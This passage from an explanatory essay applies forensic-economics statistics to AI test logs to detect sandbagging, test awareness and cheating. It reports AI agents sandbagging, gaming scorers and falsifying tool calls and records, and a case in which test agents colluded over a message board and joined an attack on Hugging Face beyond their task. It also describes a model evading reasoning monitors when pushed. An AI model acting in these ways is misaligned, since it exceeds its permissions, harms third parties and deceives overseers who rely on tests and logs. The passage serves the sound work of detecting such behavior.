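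A model's ability to recognize tests can also hide misbehavior. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary tasks and unrecognized tests, but never in tests it recognizes. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the measured rate is only 2%. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a model may appear more cooperative or honest when its release seems to depend on appearing that way.

In Haroen and colleagues' experiment, the model doubted the notice more often than it accepted it as true, and when it doubted the notice it usually answered honestly, which hid its tendency to sandbag. A small difference between the two conditions of a threshold test can therefore mean either that the model has no tendency to sandbag or that it doesn't find the threat convincing.

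Apollo Research measured GPT-5's awareness of being tested by having another model read its reasoning in 3,110 runs. In 48% of them, GPT-5 reasoned about how the test would be graded or which behavior would earn a reward. In 14%, it recognized that the test was about alignment, meaning honesty or other ethical behavior.

GPT-5 recognized that it was in an alignment test in only 7% of the runs in which it acted deceptively. Apollo later found that differences between test scenarios explained the correlation between recognizing a test and behaving better. OpenAI had originally concluded in its system card (its published report on the model's abilities and risks) that the model behaved better when it knew it was being tested. The hypothetical figures below show how differences between scenarios can produce such a correlation.

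| Scenario | Runs | Recognized as a test | Deceptive, whether recognized or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious test | 1,000 | 40% | 1% |
| Realistic task | 1,000 | 5% | 10% |

Within each scenario, the model is deceptive at the same rate whether or not it recognizes a test. When we combine the scenarios, though, it is deceptive in 9 of the 450 runs where it recognizes a test (2%) and 101 of the other 1,550 (6.5%), because most of the recognized runs come from the scenario where deception is rare. Comparing runs within the same scenario avoids mistaking this difference for an effect of recognition, just as comparing bouts between the same two wrestlers avoided a similar mistake. When Apollo did this for GPT-5, most scenarios showed no significant relationship between recognition and deception, and in one the model was deceptive more often when it recognized a test.

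This doesn't prove that awareness has no effect on GPT-5. The researchers could count awareness only when it appeared in the model's reasoning, and a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

Estimates of awareness also depend on how researchers measure it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. The choice of model that produced the ordinary-use records accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the measurements and could change which models ranked highest. A question that worked well for detecting awareness in one model could do little better than chance with another.

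Different measures can give conflicting results about whether models' awareness of being tested is rising. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, reports that the model mentioned being tested more often than Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos did. Measurements from a test called Petri showed the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that result was wrong.

A model that mentions being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Singh and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email for a company whose documents revealed its involvement in the surveillance of ethnic minorities. The model warned investors roughly as often when its reasoning mentioned a possible test as when it didn't. It may have noticed that the situation looked artificial without working out which behavior the researchers were measuring.

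For GPT-5, Apollo proposes the more direct approach of making the same scenario more or less obviously a test, or adding and removing remarks about testing in the model's reasoning, to see whether its behavior changes.

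## Using the method on AI behavior logs

A behavior log is a record of an AI system's inputs, outputs and tool calls (such as the commands it runs), along with its written reasoning if the developer keeps it. Developers collect these logs from training, tests and ordinary use, so the four steps Quetelet used on conscripts could in principle be applied to them too. A brief search of recent preprints found no study that applies forensic economics, excess-mass estimates or tests for incentive jumps to AI logs, though one may exist. The designs below are proposals based on the earlier cases.

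The closest related field is AI forensics, the investigation of AI systems after something has gone wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts such investigations by whether the investigator can examine the model and its training data, only its logs, or only its inputs and outputs. An excess-mass test needs only outputs and some knowledge of the incentives, so an outsider could sometimes run one.

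*PACE* (2026) uses statistics closer to this method. It re-examined a claim that adding more AI agents to a task makes the results worse once a single agent gets more than about 45% right. It fitted a regression that allowed for a break and found none. This wasn't a test for cheating, because nobody gained by landing on one side of 45%. But the paper warns that even a break wouldn't have shown that crossing 45% caused the change, because accuracy wasn't assigned at random, and that warning applies here too.

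### The four steps on a log

Four kinds of incentive jump seem promising. Tokens, in the second row, are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Incentive jump | What the log should record | Counterfactual | Placebo group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark on a test | Score in each run, and whether the model read about the mark | Scores on the same questions with no mark | Runs where the mark has no consequences |
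| Time or token limit | Length of each run, and what the model submitted | The same tasks with a much higher limit | Runs where nobody tells the model about the limit |
| Reward cutoff in training | Every attempt and its reward | Results on hidden tests that don't affect the reward | Attempts where the model can't read or edit the tests |
| Line between checked and unchecked work | Size of each piece of work, and who reviewed it | Work from before the review rule | Projects where people review everything |

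Each of these can make runs pile up at a threshold for innocent reasons. With a token limit, the system cuts many runs off exactly at the limit. Others may end just before it because the model can track its remaining budget and finish in time. What the model submits is more informative than when it stops. If it invents results when it runs out of budget, submissions from runs that end just before the limit should fail a later check unusually often. If the developer raises the limit, those failures should move to just below the new one.

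Reward cutoffs have a similar problem. Suppose a programming exercise pays a reward only if the program passes all 20 tests. An honest model keeps fixing its program until it passes, so a cluster of scores at 20 is weak evidence of cheating. The developer can write a second set of tests that the model never sees, much as Chicago retested suspicious classes. Say 95% of the passing programs also pass the hidden tests when the model can't touch the original ones, but only 70% do when it can. If cheats always fail the hidden tests, the honest share is 0.70/0.95, or 74%, and about a quarter of the passing programs came from cheating.

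Suppose people review only code changes of 200 lines or more, so smaller changes go unchecked. Before the rule, AI agents made 60 changes of 180 to 199 lines and 50 of 200 to 219 lines. In a similar period afterward, they made 90 and 20. The excess mass just below the threshold and the missing mass just above it are both 30 changes. The agents might be hiding bad work from reviewers, or they might be splitting up good work to get it approved faster. Reviewers could inspect a random sample of the smaller changes from before and after the rule. The share with faults would rise if the agents were hiding bad work, but not if they were harmlessly splitting up good work.

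Logs contain so many numerical limits that values will pile up suspiciously at some of them by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing AI test results, corrects for all the comparisons an investigator runs, including those the investigator might not have reported. An investigator who searches logs for thresholds likewise needs to correct for every threshold checked, reported or not.

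### A study of a two-point drop

Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of its tasks, but only 88% when a notice attaches a penalty to high scores. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the number of independent runs needed in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12] / 0.02² = 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004 ≈ 3,830.

This is fewer than the 9,800 needed to find a two-point difference around 50%, because success rates near 90% vary less by chance.

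The formula assumes that every run uses a new task, but few tests have enough tasks for that. GAIA, a test of AI agents, has only about 160 questions in its validation set. Each task can be run several times, but a repeat run adds less information than a new task would.

How much less depends on the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most questions 64 times and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information from several documents.

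With *ρ* = 0.5 and 20 runs per task, the investigator needs 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times as many runs, or about 40,000 per condition. If only 200 tasks are available, running each 20 times gives 4,000 runs, which provide as much information as 381 independent ones. The standard error of the difference between the two conditions is then 2.3 percentage points, which is larger than the drop. More reruns won't solve this, because 200 tasks can never provide more information than 200/0.5 = 400 independent runs.

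These figures assume different tasks in each condition. Using the same tasks in both restores most of the lost information, because a hard task is hard with or without the notice, and its difficulty largely cancels when we subtract one success rate from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks in such a paired study:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*₁²/*K* + *σ*₂²/*K*) / *d*²

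Here *K* is the number of runs per task in each condition and *d* is the drop. The two *σ*² terms measure variation between runs of the same task, and *ω*² measures how much the effect of the notice differs from task to task.

Since *ρ* is 0.5, half of the variance in each condition comes from differences between tasks and half from reruns. That gives 0.045 for each half without the notice and 0.0528 with it. If the tasks' success rates in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.95, then

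*ω*² = 0.045 + 0.0528 − 2 × 0.95 × √(0.045 × 0.0528) ≈ 0.0052.

With 20 runs per task, the formula gives 198 tasks. The table compares this with the other designs.

| Design | Tasks per condition | Runs per task | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each condition | 3,830 | 1 | 3,830 |
| Different tasks in each condition | About 2,000 | 20 | About 40,000 |
| Same tasks in both conditions | 198 | 20 | 3,960 |
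| Same tasks in both conditions | 2,020 | 1 | 2,020 |

The third design needs 198 tasks if the correlation is 0.95, as assumed. At 0.8, it would need 484, so it is worth measuring the correlation in a small trial first.

The last row shows that a fixed number of runs is most informative when spread over as many tasks as possible, as Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend. Once every task has been used, reruns are still useful in a paired study. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in such comparisons the noise from rerunning models usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. In this example, with one run per task, the rerun noise is about 19 times as large.

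The result of the last design is easy to picture. Of the 2,020 tasks, the model would solve about 125 only without the notice and 84 only with it. The other 1,811 turn out the same way in both conditions and don't help to decide whether the notice matters. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, compares the two smaller numbers:

(|125 − 84| − 1)² / (125 + 84) = 7.7.

The cutoff at the 5% level is 3.84, so the drop is significant.

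An investigator may only want to know whether the notice lowered success on these particular tasks, rather than on all tasks like them. Then *ω*² drops out of the formula, and about 1,920 runs per condition are enough. This narrower question is often the right one for detecting sandbagging, because a model that deliberately fails 200 particular tasks is sandbagging even if it tries its best on others.

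The standard error is easy to underestimate. Miller found that allowing for related questions could triple it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical AI tests report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is half the true one, a drop that seems to be 2.8 standard errors from zero is only 1.4.

The same paper describes two checks that would suit this study. One compares two samples from the same model, where there should be no difference, and the other tests changes with a known effect. The investigator could run the tasks twice without the notice, then once more with an instruction to fail a few of them. If the method finds a drop between the first two runs or misses the drop in the third, its result for the notice is weak evidence.

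The distribution of scores by run is also worth checking, as with Llama's lower arithmetic score. The average might have fallen from 90% to 88% because the model sandbagged on only 4% of the exams and got 40% right on those (0.96 × 90% + 0.04 × 40% = 88%). On a 50-question exam, an honest model would average 45 correct answers with a standard deviation of about 2. Four scores near 20 among 100 exams would be far more striking than the two-point drop in the average. Broken software could also ruin a whole exam, but that should happen about as often without the notice.

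### How models differ from wrestlers and teachers

An investigator can test the same model twice and change only the notice about the incentive, whereas two wrestlers may be older or injured by the time they meet again. With an agent, the investigator can sometimes restore the files and messages to their state just before a suspicious decision, then rerun that decision a hundred times with the incentive and a hundred times without it.

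Rerunning a model requires access to it, which investigators may not have after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test to tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, couldn't rerun the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Even with access, METR would have had difficulty recreating a situation that depended on hundreds of other agents.

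Copies of one model also aren't independent actors. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for several hours before the attack soon joined it. Most of them ran on the same model and they were reading one another's messages, so this is much less surprising than if 533 strangers had each made that decision alone. With a correlation of only 0.1 between their decisions, 533 agents provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

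Repeated runs let an investigator learn what one model tends to do in one situation, but they are poor evidence about other models. They also don't provide the kind of placebo group that made the sumo case convincing, because wrestlers differed in their willingness to cheat and copies of a model presumably differ much less. The investigator has to create a comparison by changing the incentive, removing the means to cheat, or testing a different model.

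A model may not know where the line is, but an investigator can often check the log to see whether that information was in the model's input. A model can also respond to a line that doesn't exist. The agents in July believed that the automatic scorer would read their records and fail them if they had obtained the answer improperly, so they worked hard on ways to falsify those records. METR understands that OpenAI never implemented such a check. An investigator who looked only at the actual scoring rules would have found no reason for the falsification.

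### What "deliberate" can mean for a model

In the earlier cases, "deliberate" meant that the outcome responded to the incentive while ability and the task stayed the same. Training can produce such a response without the model planning it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that were rewarded more likely. If answers longer than 1,000 tokens get no reward, answers of 1,050 tokens become rarer, and lengths may pile up just under 1,000. This can happen even if the model has never read or reasoned about the 1,000-token limit.

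Changing the stated limit can distinguish a habit left over from training from a response to what the model reads. Suppose a model was trained with a limit of 1,000 tokens, and the developer then tells it that the limit is 1,500. If its token counts still cluster just under 1,000, the pattern is a habit from training. If they now cluster just under 1,500, the model is using the new information.

Neither result shows a deviation, because the developer presumably wants the model to respect the limit. The behavior also has to break a rule or go against the principal's wishes, and the model must have had the information to recognize this. A reasonable standard would be to call a model's deviation deliberate if it meets these conditions:

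- The behavior changes when only the incentive changes.
- It conflicts with an instruction that the model has read.
- It continues after someone removes any ambiguity in the instruction.

DeepSeek R1 came close to meeting all three parts of the standard when it sandbagged in about a third of runs despite being asked to show its maximum ability. Applying the standard doesn't require deciding whether a model has desires or is conscious. In some ways it is stricter than the standard for people, since nobody could rerun a wrestler's bout with clearer instructions.

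The July incident clearly meets the second condition. The instructions limited agents to one specific method, and many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But a researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's requests. METR didn't investigate how the behavior arose in training, so it can't say how much of the behavior was a trained habit.

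The word "deliberate" can also refer to the intentions of the people who built the model. According to *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, investigators can rarely tell from a model's behavior alone whether someone introduced a property on purpose or it emerged by accident. A model can deviate deliberately, by the standard above, even if nobody meant to train it to.

A developer needs to know whether a model is acting out of habit or responding to information, because the remedies differ. Changing the reward should weaken a habit. If the model responds to what it reads about the stakes, the developer also has to doubt any test that reveals them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the "motives" behind the worst ones and how training and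 deployment produced those motives.

### Reading motives in the logs

METR's investigators had direct evidence of motive, which economists rarely get. They examined about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators used AI agents to label the reasons that 100 participating agents gave when they joined the attack. The labelers, who could assign several reasons to each agent, found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' records. When the labelers had to choose one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR considers these two motives hard to tell apart and didn't have time to check the labels carefully. It is plausible that most agents wanted to learn about the scorer, but the exact percentages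 depend heavily on how the investigators asked the question.

The records themselves had problems:

- At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. All the examples that METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.
- The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made errors. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't exclude the possibility that its analysis was deliberately misleading.

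An AI agent that can edit the log is like a Chicago teacher who "cleans" the answer sheets. The best protection is a second record that the agent can't reach, such as a log kept by a separate computer. Investigators can then compare the two, as economists did with ski resorts' snow reports and weather station data.

The reasoning also lacks a comparison group, though the cybersecurity test accidentally contained one. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, so an agent could pass them only by cheating. METR reports that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

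A forensic study could measure how much more often agents with impossible tasks cheated than agents with solvable ones. It should count only what each agent did before first reading other agents' messages, because the messages drew in agents regardless of their task. METR's transcripts can't provide this comparison, since OpenAI selected them largely by searching for agents that had used the message board. The study would need a random sample of all the agents in the test. It would also have to allow for the extra time agents may spend on impossible tasks, which gives them more chances to come across a way to cheat.

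### When the result depends on what counts as cheating

Investigators who find cheating in a log have to decide what to do with those runs. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids.

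| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, while counting it as success assumes that it could have. Discarding the attempts would overstate the model's ability if the model mostly cheats when it is stuck. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

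The better solution is to fix the bug that allowed the cheating and rerun the task, much like Chicago's supervised retest. This would show how often the model succeeds without that bug, though the model might find another. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular test, and a fair comparison of two models requires giving both the same instructions.

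### When reasoning becomes less informative

Written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected.

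That result shows what Astra can do under pressure, but it doesn't show that Astra sandbags on its own. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. But it is hard to tell whether a model that leaves fewer traces is misbehaving less or hiding its misbehavior better. METR raised the same concern in June, before Astra's release, writing that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies.

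OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. The paired study of a two-point drop is one, because it uses only the model's results. It would detect sandbagging even if the reasoning looked innocent, provided that the model sandbags more with the notice than without it. It would miss a model that sandbags on every test of dangerous skills, with or without a notice, just as it would miss a salesperson who always shirks.
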